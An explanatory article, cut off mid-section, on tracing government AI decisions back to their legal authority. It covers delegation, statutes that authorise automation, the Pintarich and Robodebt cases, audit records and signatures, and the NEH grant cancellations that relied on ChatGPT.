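# Tracing Government AI Decisions to Their Legal Authority

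## The chain from statute to recorded decision

A public body may act on people only with a power that the law gives it. When a welfare office refuses a payment or a licensing office cancels a permit, the person affected can ask what gave it the right to do so. A full answer starts with the law and ends with the record in that person's file. Many agencies now use automated systems, some of them built on AI, to read applications, recommend outcomes and sometimes make decisions. When they do, the answer must also explain what allowed the agency to use the system, which rules the system applied, and what it did in this case.

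A chain of authority is the set of linked records that lead from a statute through delegation and policy to one decision. *Principle of Democracy Watered Down by the Federal Constitutional Court*, a law article, describes a similar requirement in German constitutional law for an "unbroken chain of legitimation" from the people to those who take official decisions. That chain goes back to the voters, while an auditor can stop at the statute. The German requirement also covers internal acts that prepare a decision, so on that reading it would apply to software that only drafts a refusal.

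### The heating grant, an invented example

In this invented example, a statute lets an agency pay a heating grant of 400 to a household that had an income below 1,500 last month and is in "severe hardship". The agency uses an AI agent, a program built on a language model that can act on its own, such as by opening files and ordering payments. The agent runs in a commercial cloud, on computers that a company owns and rents out. It reads applications, pays some grants and proposes refusals, which an official confirms or rejects.

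One household reports an income of 1,430 and encloses a letter from its electricity supplier threatening to cut off its power. The agent proposes a refusal, stating that the papers do not show severe hardship, and the official confirms the refusal.

Anyone can check that 1,430 is below 1,500, but deciding whether a disconnection letter amounts to severe hardship takes judgement. The chain from statute to recorded decision is hardest to maintain where such judgement is needed.

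### The links

| Link | What it is | What it must prove to the next link | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The source of statutory authority: a power to act that a legislature has given to a named office or body, with its conditions | That the power exists, who holds it and on what conditions | The agency may pay 400 to a household below 1,500 and in severe hardship |
| Delegation | A formal act by which the holder of a power lets someone else exercise it, within stated limits | That this official held the power on this day, for this kind of decision | The agency lets its grants officers decide applications |
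| Operating policy | The rules, thresholds, prompts and instructions by which an agency applies a statute to cases | That each rule has a source in the statute, and that someone entitled to approve it did so | A written test for "severe hardship", and the prompt that passes the test to the agent |
| Authorisation of the system | A mandate: a signed, machine-readable authorisation stating what an AI agent may do, for whom, within what limits and for how long | That this system had permission for this step | The agent may pay grants; it may propose refusals but not issue them |
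| Decision record | The stored account of one decision: inputs, versions of model and policy, output, human action and legal basis | To the household, an auditor or a court: what happened in this case, and which statute, delegation, policy and mandate stood behind it | The file on the refusal |

An act beyond the legal power of whoever acted is ultra vires, and a court can set it aside. An agency that automates a decision may need legal authority for the automation as well as for the decision. *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide from the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which handles complaints about Australia's federal agencies, tells agencies to identify both. The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from the OPC, which drafts Australia's federal bills, requires express legislative authority wherever a system itself makes an administrative decision under legislation. That rule covers the grants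 that the agent pays unaided but not the refusals it only proposes.

At the policy link, the agency's rules can drift from the statute's words. If the agency's prompt told the agent to count only households whose supplier had already cut them off, that rule would narrow "severe hardship" and break the chain, even if the agent followed the prompt exactly. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommends citing the section or subsection each rule came from, so that a reviewer can check the rule's source and staff can find the rule when the law changes.

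Machine-readable mandates are the newest part of the chain. *Mandato* (2026), a design still under construction, uses a mandate that states which tools an agent may use and with what settings, expires after a set period, and can be revoked. The design blocks anything the mandate does not cover. An agency can instead authorise a system in an ordinary memo, but then no program can check the agent's actions against the memo as they happen.

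The dates must also be in the right order. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) is about software teams that release AI systems, but its condition of "authority continuity" also applies well to agencies. The condition requires that the authorisation granted covers what was deployed, has the right scope, came from a person entitled to give it, and was given at the right time relative to the evidence. If the agency approved its hardship test on 10 March, the test cannot support a refusal made on 3 March, even if every document in the file is genuine.

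### What an auditor would ask about the refusal

An auditor who pulls the file on this one household would want to know:

- Which provision gave the agency the power to decide this application, and was it in force that day?
- Does the law let software take part in the decision, and how far?
- Which official confirmed the refusal, and did that official hold a delegation that covered it?
- What test for "severe hardship" did the agency apply, who approved it and when, and which words of the statute does it rest on?
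- Did the agent have permission to propose a refusal, and did it stop at proposing?
- Which model ran, with which instructions, and did it read the disconnection letter?
- What did the agent put out, and what did the official look at before confirming?
- Has anyone changed the record since, and how would the auditor find out?

The Commonwealth Ombudsman calls on agencies to design systems that disclose who made a decision, under what authority and how. The checklist in the Ombudsman's guide also covers whether the audit trail begins with the authority or delegation in the legislation. Computer logs don't usually begin there, because engineers tend to start from the incoming request.

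An agency that did not plan for these questions often cannot answer them later. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, call one cause "unwitting opacity", which arises when the people who build and run a system do not think to record the organisational side of it. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, illustrate the result with an imagined bank whose chatbot gives a customer bad mortgage advice. The investigators need to know which model version was live, which prompt templates it used, and who approved them. Ojewale and colleagues write that in many current deployments such facts are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

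If the agency publishes the first link, the public can check it without opening a file. *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), recommends that agencies name the statute that grants their power.

### Explanation, accuracy and fairness are separate matters

Ojewale and colleagues define traceability as the ability to reconstruct which artifacts, configurations and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time, by linking outcomes back to design choices, data and responsible parties. *Outlining Traceability* (2021) uses the term more broadly, to include an account of how a system was created and for what purpose, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does. Answering the household's question about right requires only the narrower sense. Three other properties are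 easily mistaken for traceability in this sense.

The chain does not need to explain the model's reasoning. It needs to show which model received which documents, what the model produced, and who then did what under which power. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that an advanced AI's reasons for a decision exist, if anywhere, in activation patterns (the numbers inside the model as it runs) that people cannot at present interpret. Even a perfect reading of those patterns could not reveal that the official who confirmed the decision had no delegated power to do so. Cobbe and colleagues argue more broadly that problems with a decision often originate outside the model, in the purpose someone used it for or the assumptions behind its design. They would have reviewers examine the whole process, as English courts do when they review an official's decision.

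This does not excuse the agency from giving reasons. The Commonwealth Ombudsman expects a statement of reasons to set out findings of fact, weigh the evidence and show that the decision lies within power, and does not accept a printout of the outcome in its place. If the agency's view on hardship is opaque and the official added no reasoning, a good record will show that nobody gave a reason. The two properties therefore overlap where a decision calls for judgement, which is presumably why *Accountability*, a page of Australian federal guidance on AI, asks agencies to consider what records they will keep of the decision-maker's reasoning at those points.

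Neither accuracy nor traceability guarantees the other. If the agent misreads an income of 1,430 as 1,930 and proposes a refusal, a complete chain lets the auditor find the error in minutes, but it is still an error. If the household did earn 1,930 but the official who refused it had no delegated authority, the outcome matches the statute but the refusal may still be ultra vires. Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Legitimacy and Accountability in the Information-Era Administrative State*, argue that neither accuracy nor efficiency is enough on its own to judge whether a system is legitimate. Any system makes mistakes, and they put as much weight on whether the agency admits and corrects them.

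A chain can also be sound at every link even if the rule itself is unfair. The heating statute sets the same limit of 1,500 for a single pensioner and a family of six. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) use the term "procedural regularity" for decisions made under announced rules that the agency applies consistently, and they say explicitly that it does not guarantee good policy. They add that some properties, such as discrimination, show up only when someone compares many people's outcomes. One household's file cannot show whether the agent refuses one group more often than another, but a few thousand files might.

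Traceability addresses a doubt that remains after an agency publishes its rules. As Kroll and colleagues observe, people can read a rule and still wonder whether the agency used it in their own case.

### Hashes and digital signatures

Much of the auditor's work is checking whether two documents are the same, for instance whether the hardship policy on file today is the one that applied on the day of the refusal. The auditor can do this with a hash, a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data changes. SHA-256, a common hash algorithm, turns the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into 64 characters that begin d7a8fbb3. Adding a full stop to the end of the sentence produces a hash that begins ef537f25. The output is the same length for a sentence, a policy manual or an entire AI model. If the agency recorded the hash of its policy in March, the auditor can hash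 the file again in June and compare the two.

NIST, the US standards institute, calls the algorithms in its hash standard secure because nobody can feasibly find two messages with the same hash or recover a message from its hash. But when there are few possible messages, someone can recover the message by trying them all. A hash of the household's income alone doesn't conceal the income, since anyone can hash every whole number up to 1,500 and look for the match.

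A cryptographic commitment deals with this by mixing in a secret value, the opening key. Kroll and colleagues compare it to a sealed envelope. The agency could publish a commitment to its hardship policy in March without revealing the policy, then give the policy and the key to a court in June. The court could then verify that nobody had swapped the policy in between. If the agency lost the key or refused to produce it, the court would know that something was wrong, but not what.

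None of this identifies an author, but a digital signature does. It is a code made with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. In the example, the head of the grants office signs the hardship policy with a private key that nobody else holds. Months later, the auditor runs the policy file, the signature and the public key through a checking program. The check fails if someone has changed 1,500 to 1,400 in the file since it was signed, or if the signature was made with a different key. NIST's *Digital Signatures* lists the same two assurances, that the claimed signatory signed and that the information has not changed since. NIST also notes that the recipient can show the signature to a third party as evidence, so the signer cannot easily disown it.

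A signature shows that a file was signed with a particular key, but not that the file's contents are true. A reader has to check the delegation to find out whether the key belongs to the head of grants and whether the head of grants had the power to approve a policy.

Many records rely on names where they could use hashes. Azarang read the documentation of 47 platforms for building software and running AI systems and found none that by default recorded a hash-based identity for everything that shapes an AI system's behaviour: model version, instructions, tools and settings. Of the 27 platforms for serving models and agents, 16 gave that bundle a version number. But people can get version labels wrong, and one system that Azarang describes had the wrong release name for twelve releases in a row while its hashes were correct throughout. The survey graded manuals, not running systems, so some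 platforms may record more than they document. Still, an agency that keeps the default settings will probably have a file that reads "hardship policy, version 3", and will have to trust that version 3 never changed.

### When another company runs the machines

If the heating agent ran in the agency's own server room, the agency would control the machines and the auditor could inspect them. In a commercial cloud, the operator's staff control the layer beneath the agency's software. Someone with that control could in principle edit a log, replace the model, or use a signing key held in the machine's memory, and the agency's screens might show nothing unusual. The Commonwealth Ombudsman wants audit trails that users cannot alter, but a cloud administrator is not a user of the grants system.

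If the record names the wrong model, the cause is more likely to be an update the supplier didn't announce than bad faith. Azarang cites a study of nine companies that serve their own models and seven that host models for customers. None of them published information that would let an outsider verify that the model in use was the one in the documentation.

According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, hiring an external provider does not relieve an agency of its duties, so the agency must still answer for the decision. But Cohen and colleagues find that US agencies have trouble seeing how the tools they buy from vendors are configured or how they operate in real time. The public sees even less, because an exception for trade secrets in US freedom-of-information law covers many features of those tools. Ojewale and colleagues assume that no single organisation controls the whole life of a language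 model, so they design their audit trail to work across several organisations with partial information. For the heating grant, the model's developer, the cloud company and the agency each hold part of the record.

The auditor is therefore taking evidence from parties with a stake in the result. The agency wants its refusal to stand, and the cloud company wants to keep its contract. A signature proves only that a key was used, and the company may control the machine that holds the key. For the last links of the chain, the auditor needs evidence that neither party could have rewritten, such as a statement signed by the processor about which software it started.

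## When the law lets a machine decide

An agency that lets a machine settle a case needs two powers. The power to decide is its statutory authority to grant, refuse, charge or cancel something. The power to automate is legal permission to have a machine do this instead of a person. The heating statute gives the agency the power to decide but doesn't mention computers, so when the agent pays a grant that no official has looked at, an auditor can ask what allowed the agent to pay it.

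### Delegation

Legislatures usually give a power to the holder of a senior office, who delegates because one person cannot decide thousands of cases. But under an old rule, *delegatus non potest delegare*, someone entrusted with a power may not pass it on without permission, because the legislature chose that office and might not have trusted another with it. If a statute tells a minister to decide licence applications and the minister leaves them to a contractor, the contractor's refusal is ultra vires even if the minister would have refused too.

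Many statutes let officials delegate their powers, and large agencies depend on this. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the power to cancel interest on unpaid tax belonged to the Commissioner of Taxation, who had delegated it to the holder of the office of Deputy Commissioner. An officer in Hobart was authorised to use it in the Deputy Commissioner's name. He thought a more senior colleague had to approve any amount above A$75,000, but he had legal authority to cancel all of the interest in the case, about A$335,000. An auditor therefore has to read the delegation itself, because the staff who work under it may be wrong about what it allows.

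Delegation clauses typically let the holder of a power delegate it to officers, employees or the occupants of named positions, and a program is none of these. Nor is a program much like the Hobart officer, whom a superior could question, correct or discipline. These differences matter only when no official makes the decision. If an official uses a program as a tool and then decides, the power stays with the official.

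### Statutes that authorise automation

| Law | Source of the power to automate | Decisions that call for judgement |
|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22(2)(b) | A separate EU or national law that authorises the decision and lays down safeguards | No special rule |
| Germany: Administrative Procedure Act, section 35a | A legal provision that permits full automation | Not allowed where the authority has discretion or a margin of assessment |
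| Australia: Social Security (Administration) Act, section 6A | An arrangement that the head of the department makes under the Act | No exclusion in the clause |
| Finland: rules of 2023 | A general statute, plus a formal deployment decision by the authority | Allowed only if an official has assessed the points that need judgement |

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. Paragraph 2(b) lifts that restriction where EU or national law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights and interests. Paragraph 2(b) doesn't itself give any agency the power to automate, so tracing a decision's legal authority must include finding the law that authorises it. Article 22 guarantees human intervention only for decisions that rest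 on a contract or on consent, so a person whose case an agency automates under paragraph 2(b) must look for safeguards in the authorising law.

Germany's section 35a allows an automated decision only if a legal provision permits the automation and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion is a choice about the result, as when an agency "may" pay. A margin of assessment, which is rarer, is an area where the courts largely accept the official's evaluation, such as the grading of an exam. Vague words alone do not create one, because German courts usually decide for themselves what a statutory term means. "Severe hardship" might therefore not rule out automation under section 35a. The word "may" probably would, and the heating statute permits the agency to pay without requiring it to. Germany's tax and social security codes are looser and let an authority automate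 a decision unless the case gives a reason for an official to handle it.

In Australia, section 6A lets the Secretary, who heads the department, arrange for computer programs to make decisions under social security law. The law treats a decision made this way as the Secretary's own, even if the Secretary has never heard of the person whose payment the program stopped. Lawyers call this a deeming clause, meaning that the law treats something as true whether or not it is.

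According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), parliament added section 6A in 2001, and the department has counted 46 pieces of federal legislation with clauses that authorise automation. Some of these clauses cover only specific decisions, while others cover every decision under an Act or extend to other official actions, such as investigating a matter. Most refer to a "computer program", but the passports law uses the phrase "methods (including technologies)".

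According to the OPC, the deeming clause is there because administrative law needs a natural person, identified by position or title, to have ultimate responsibility for the decision. This is usually the minister or the head of the agency, though the OPC also allows for a body with its own legal personality. The clause establishes whose decision it is, but does not make the decision lawful or show that anyone considered the case.

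Australian practice restricts the automation of judgement less firmly than section 35a does. The OPC tells agencies to consult the Attorney-General's Department before they ask for a clause that lets a program make discretionary or evaluative decisions. Its examples include whether someone is a "fit and proper person" or has made reasonable efforts, and "severe hardship" would be a similar test. Senate committees will then consider whether the program might fetter the discretion, which means applying criteria rigidly where the official should have weighed the individual case.

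Finland changed its general administrative law in 2023. An authority may now decide a matter automatically if nothing in it needs case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already considered the points that do. The decision must follow processing rules that the authority wrote in advance on the basis of the law. This requirement suits if-then rules and leaves little room for using a language model to interpret a disconnection letter. Under this law, the heating agent could calculate and pay a grant once an official had found severe hardship, but it could not make that finding.

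The Finnish authority must also make a formal deployment decision before it starts using an automated process. The constitution makes officials answerable for the lawfulness of their official acts, but when a process is automated, no official decides the individual case. The deployment decision is an official act that someone can answer for. It also gives an auditor a dated document for that particular process, which neither section 6A nor section 35a does by itself.

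### Pintarich and the letter nobody decided to send

In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian tax office A$1,156,787.72, of which about A$821,000 was tax and the rest interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. After some phone calls, an officer in Hobart typed details into a template, and a computer produced a letter bearing the Deputy Commissioner's name. The tax office agreed in the letter to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" that included estimated interest up to that date. The officer had not read the letter before it was sent, and he later testified that the sentence about interest should not have been there. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed from a bank and paid on time.

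The tax office then pursued the remaining interest, and in May 2016 it agreed to cancel only part of it. Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power in the 2014 letter and could not use it again on worse terms, so the 2016 decision was ultra vires. Both sides accepted that this would be true if the letter was a decision.

Two of the three Federal Court of Australia judges held that the letter was not a decision to cancel the interest. They agreed with Pintarich that the letter, on its natural reading, said the lump sum cleared the whole debt. But they held that a decision to cancel interest requires an official to reach a conclusion through a mental process and an outward act to express that conclusion. The officer had thought about giving Pintarich time to pay, but had reached no conclusion on the interest, partly because he believed he lacked the authority to cancel it.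 The majority accepted that the result might look unfair, but thought such a situation was unlikely to arise very often.

Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the outward act as a decision. The letter met that test. He compared it to a letter that an official dictates, a typist gets wrong, and the official signs without checking. In his view, an agency in that position can't later claim that it never made a decision. His test has limits, since he would let people ignore a tax demand from a dog catcher. He thought that the expectation of human thought behind every decision "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", and he doubted that cases like Pintarich's would stay rare.

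In October 2018 the High Court refused to hear a further appeal (The Tax Institute, 2018), so the majority's view stands. That view suits automation poorly. A template letter goes wrong only occasionally, but a fully automated system never involves the mental process that the majority required, even when it works perfectly. If the heating agent wrote to a household awarding 400 and the agency later changed its mind, the agency could argue that nobody had decided to pay. Kerr's test would protect the household but hold agencies to some of their software's mistakes. That burden is limited, because Australian law sometimes lets an agency disregard an invalid decision and decide again. The Deputy Commissioner chose not to make that argument against Pintarich.

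*The Rise of Automated Decision-Making in the Administrative State* (2021), an article on the public law blog AUSPUBLAW, extends the majority's reasoning. It argues that a decision made with no human involvement is probably not a "decision" under the main federal statute on judicial review, so agencies might automate to avoid review. That is possible, but the judges did not decide the point. The majority found the cases on that statute of little help and accepted that their own definition might not suit every issue.

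A deeming clause removes much of the difficulty, because the program's output counts as a decision whether or not anybody thought about it. Some difficulty may remain, because section 6A covers programs that the Secretary has arranged to use for making decisions. The Hobart template was there to produce letters, and an agency with a clause like section 6A could still argue that it had never arranged to use its letter-writing software for making decisions.

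### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services had a power to automate when it began the scheme now known as Robodebt, because section 6A had been in force since 2001, but it lacked the power to raise many of the debts.

The department launched the scheme in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits, going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The scheme compared the annual income employers had reported to the tax office with the fortnightly income recipients had reported when they claimed. If the two did not match and the recipient supplied no payslips or similar proof, the system spread the annual figure evenly over the period of employment, often the whole year. It then recalculated the benefit for each fortnight and issued a demand for the difference.

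Suppose someone earns 2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and earns nothing for the remaining 13. The system divides the annual income of 26,000 by 26 and attributes 1,000 to every fortnight, including those in which the person earned nothing. Suppose also that the benefit is 600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 200. The person was entitled to the full 600 while out of work, but with an income of 1,000 the benefit would be 600 minus half of 800, or 200. The system therefore calculates an overpayment of 400 for each of the 13 fortnights without work and bills 5,200 to someone who reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

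Every number in this calculation was correct, but the annual total can't show when the person earned the money. Someone who earned 1,000 every fortnight would have the same 26,000. Averaging is accurate for people with steady pay, but many people on benefits don't have it. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later inquiry, made this point in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation. Students were especially exposed to this error because the academic and tax years don't coincide.

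Averaging was legally flawed because the statute set benefits by fortnightly income. A debt existed only if the person had received too much in particular fortnights, and the department had to be satisfied of that before it could demand repayment. It could not be satisfied by an average, which does not establish what happened in any particular fortnight. *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, an article in the Law Society of New South Wales's journal, LSJ, reports the inquiry's finding that officials had used averaging before, but seldom, and usually with the recipient's agreement and alongside other information. Robodebt removed those conditions and was planned to cover more than 850,000 cases.

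In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised that averaging in this way would not be consistent with the legislation. The 2015 cabinet proposal nevertheless stated that the law did not need to change. In 2018 an outside law firm gave the department draft advice that averaging alone could not support a debt, and the department left it as a draft. The Solicitor-General reached the same conclusion in September 2019. Two months later, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the Federal Court declared, with the government's consent, that her debt was not valid.

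In the meantime, most people had paid. Justice Kerr pointed out in Pintarich that many invalid decisions keep their practical effect until someone affected goes to court. When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it recorded that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The government repaid the money and added A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

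The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, found that averaging as the scheme used it did not produce accurate results or comply with the law. SBS reported that the commission's head, Catherine Holmes, called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism" that was "neither fair nor legal". The commission heard 115 witnesses and received more than 958,000 documents from the government, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). A single page comparing the averaging rule with the fortnightly income test would have shown in 2015 that the averaging lacked legal authority.

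Several recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme would put such a page in the file. The Commission recommended that every new policy proposal in the budget process state whether it needs a change in the law to be lawful, and include any legal advice on that question. It also recommended that the Department of Social Services finalise any draft legal advice within three months or record why it has not. These measures concern the power to decide, and they would be just as useful for a scheme that clerks ran by hand.

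### Australia's federal framework

The commission also recommended that the federal government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in its services. Under it, affected people would have a clear way to seek review, departments would explain their automated processes in plain language, and outside experts could examine the business rules and algorithms. The commission separately recommended a body to monitor and audit such systems. In its *Government Response*, the Australian Government accepted the commission's numbered recommendations, fully or in principle.

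Progress since then has been slow. The Attorney-General's Department held a consultation from November 2024 to January 2025. Its summary, *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025), counted 41 public submissions and reported that the department was considering them. In July 2026, three years after the commission reported, ministers listed the framework in the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* and put the Attorney-General in charge, but the commitment was still to "develop" it. Until the framework exists, agencies rely on the scattered clauses that the department has counted.

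Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a private member's bill in the lower house on 7 September 2026. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes one standard for the whole government: disclosure of where agencies automate, human oversight with the ability to override in high-risk cases, and a fast right to review. OPAX, a site that tracks parliament, adds in its summary, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), that the bill would generally bar agencies from automating discretionary judgements. The bill would not grant new power to automate, so agencies would still need a clause in some other Act. Private members' bills rarely pass without government support.

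Parliament has kept adding clauses that let computers make decisions. One clause in the 2026 bill to reform the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people, would let them do much more than arithmetic. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported in July that the bill would let computer systems make "evaluative determinations", a term that covers exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objected that the bill lacked adequate safeguards and would make an automated decision harder to review. The government moved further amendments in August, and parliament passed the bill on 19 August, according to the NDIS Commission's *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026* (2026).

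A dispute over aged care shows why critics worry about judgement in particular. From November 2025, a mandatory tool used data collected by human assessors to set older people's level of funded support, and the assessors could not override the result. iTnews reports that some people whose health had worsened were assigned less support than before, and that the health department received 834 requests for internal review. The Senate passed a bill to make such tools support professional judgement rather than replace it. Kate Chaney MP wrote in September that the government had since agreed to a fix, but only for results that are "clearly incorrect".

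Even where a law lets an agency automate decisions, the public may not know whether the agency does so. iTnews reported that the OAIC checked the websites of 23 agencies with authority to automate and found that only four disclosed doing so. From 10 December 2026, the Privacy Act will require privacy policies to explain how organisations use personal information in automated decisions that significantly affect people. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* notes that this duty can apply even where a person makes the final decision. The duty concerns disclosure, so an agency that complies with it may still have no power to automate.

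### A specific clause or a general power

Some lawyers and officials would prefer not to need a specific clause. Agencies have always chosen their own tools, such as spreadsheets, without a statute authorising each one. The Attorney-General's Department accepts that a department needs no legislation to automate general administration, such as sorting a minister's mail. It also notes that administrative law applies in the same way whether a person or a system decides, so an unfair or irrational decision can be challenged in either case. Specific clauses also have drawbacks. Australia's vary in wording and reach because parliament wrote them one at a time over more than two decades, and the royal commission criticised the result. The UK has moved towards general permission, with safeguards set out in the new Article 22C of its data protection law.

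This argument is convincing when a program is only a tool, but weak when the program makes the decision. The rule against delegating a power lets the legislature control who uses it, and an agency that hands decisions to a program on its own initiative takes that control away. A general power also does not solve the Pintarich problem, because it does not turn an output that nobody considered into a decision. Finally, putting a clause that authorizes automated decisions in a bill forces a debate about what the machine will judge. Santow could object to "evaluative determinations" because the words were in a bill, and he might not have learned of them until someone complained if the agency had relied on a general power.

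But legislatures rarely pass clauses that are specific to one system. Section 6A names no program and covers all of social security law, so an agency could cite the words that authorised a payment calculator in 2001 to authorise a language model today. A clause for every system would go out of date whenever an agency changed its software. It makes more sense for the legislature to decide which kinds of decision a machine may make, and to require the agency to publish a decision for each system it uses. Finland comes closest to this. Australia's 2024 law on a register of text-message senders is a step in the same direction. It requires the head of the communications regulator to publish the existence of an automation arrangement and the provisions it covers.

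The heating grant would need a clause in its statute that permits automated payments and specifies whether the agent may assess hardship. A dated decision would then name the agent and the applications it may handle. These two documents would not have stopped Robodebt, because permission to automate decisions does not expand the agency's power to make them. The agency must therefore also check each rule in the software against the statute it applies.

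## Who decided when an official signs a machine's recommendation

On paper, an official with a delegated power makes every heating refusal, so the agency needs no legal power to automate refusals. But if officials confirm whatever the agent proposes, the agency has in practice automated its refusals without a law that permits it, and its files will still record each refusal as an official's decision.

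### Formal and actual decision-makers

The formal decision-maker is the person whom the law or the record of the decision names as having made it. The actual decision-maker is the person whose own conclusion about the case settled the outcome. Someone whose colleagues ignored their conclusion did not decide the case, and neither did someone who could have changed the result but never considered the case.

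Suppose the agency's log contains the entry "refusal confirmed, officer 114, 10:42:07" with a valid digital signature. The officer may have read the disconnection letter and agreed with the agent. The officer may also have clicked through fifty proposals without opening any of them, or disagreed but confirmed anyway because a manager had told the team to stop rejecting proposals. A colleague may also have used the officer's login. The log entry would look the same in all these cases, and the signature would be valid.

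There are reasons to treat the signature as settling who decided. Officials who sign accept responsibility, and people need to be able to rely on official letters, as Joseph Pintarich did when he borrowed money to pay the tax office. But holding an agency to a signed letter protects the recipient only when the letter contains good news. If a signature also settled the matter for refusals, the recipient could not challenge a refusal on the ground that nobody with the power to refuse had used it.

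### The humanities grants

In early April 2025, US officials cancelled more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) grants to scholars, writers and institutions, worth over $100 million in total. Scholarly associations and grantees sued. On 7 May 2026, Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* that the cancellations were unlawful. Much of her 143-page opinion is about who decided to cancel the grants.

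Congress gave the power over NEH grants to the agency's chair, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. The National Council on the Humanities, made up of the chair and 26 private citizens, advises the chair. With narrow exceptions, the chair may not approve or reject an application before receiving the Council's recommendation, but does not have to follow it. Once NEH has awarded a grant, the statute deals with grantees individually, and the chair may impose certain consequences on a grantee the chair determines has substantially failed to satisfy the grant's purposes. Adam Wolfson, who had worked at NEH for about two decades, could recall only a couple of terminations, which involved grantees who had broken the terms of their grants.

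The 2025 cancellations were the work of staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had created by executive order that January. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, both in their twenties, had never worked in government or administered grants before joining the administration. The president had ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), among other subjects, and NEH staff had already rated their grants high, medium, low or "not applicable" on that basis.

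Fox wanted more grants to cancel, so he went through the ones that NEH staff had rated "not applicable". For each one, he gave ChatGPT the short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with yes or no and to keep its answer under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and he testified that he did not know how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

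ChatGPT answered yes for a project to digitise recordings of Boston Pops concerts, on the grounds that sharing cultural heritage promotes diversity. It also answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany and for an edition of the inscribed laws of ancient Rome. The words "at all" made such answers likely, since almost any humanities project concerns some group of people.

Fox pasted the answers into his spreadsheets as "DEI rationales", combined them with the ratings from NEH staff, and sent the resulting lists to Michael McDonald, the acting chair. Nobody told McDonald that ChatGPT had written the rationales. He later testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing which grants to end.

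On 31 March, Fox wrote to McDonald that "we're getting pressure from the top on this" and asked him to say if he was "no longer interested". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the message was a tactic to speed things up. McDonald replied on 1 April that there was no justification for cancelling a project where a rationale made clear that it had no DEI component. But he added, "Either way, as you've made clear, it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

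DOGE staff drafted the termination notices and sent them from email addresses outside NEH. Each notice ended with "/s/ Michael McDonald", which McDonald testified he had not typed. One version told grantees that their grant "materially fails to comply" with its terms, although DOGE staff had not checked whether any grantee had complied. That version did not mention ChatGPT or DEI.

### How the court found out who decided

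The government argued that McDonald had made the decisions and DOGE had only advised him. It had some evidence: his name was on the notices, he testified that he "was the final decider", and the executive orders gave DOGE an advisory role. In 2025, before the plaintiffs had obtained the government's internal documents, the same judge held that they had not shown they were likely to succeed in their claim that DOGE had acted without authority.

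At first the government produced 27 documents as the complete record of the decision. All came from NEH, and none showed who had chosen the grants or by what criteria, or that anyone had used AI. The judge ordered the government to add to the record and allowed the plaintiffs to seek further evidence. The government then handed over about 3,700 more documents, and the plaintiffs' lawyers questioned the officials under oath.

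| Evidence | What the court learned from it |
|---|---|
| Fox's working spreadsheet | The prompt, the grant descriptions and ChatGPT's answers |
| The lists that Fox sent to McDonald | Fox had copied ChatGPT's rationales word for word |
| McDonald's email of 1 April 2025 | He had objected, and he regarded the decision as DOGE's |
| The notices and the accounts that sent them | DOGE staff had written and sent the notices over McDonald's name |
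| Emails from NEH staff to grantees | A division director had written that "this was not an agency decision" |
| Sworn testimony | Fox and Cavanaugh had overruled McDonald, who could not explain why some grants survived and others did not |

The evidence existed because Fox worked in a spreadsheet and several people wrote candid emails, though nobody had created these documents to show who decided. Some evidence may have been lost, because the officials also used Signal, a messaging app, which had automatically deleted some of their messages. McMahon, who called the surviving record "damning enough", declined to penalise the government for the deletions because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not shown that anyone meant to keep them out of court.

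An auditor who looks into the heating refusals can't count on finding similar evidence, because an official who confirms an agent's proposals has no reason to email the agent and complain that the decision isn't the official's to make. Unless the agency keeps other evidence, the file may contain only the log entry.

### The court looked past the signature

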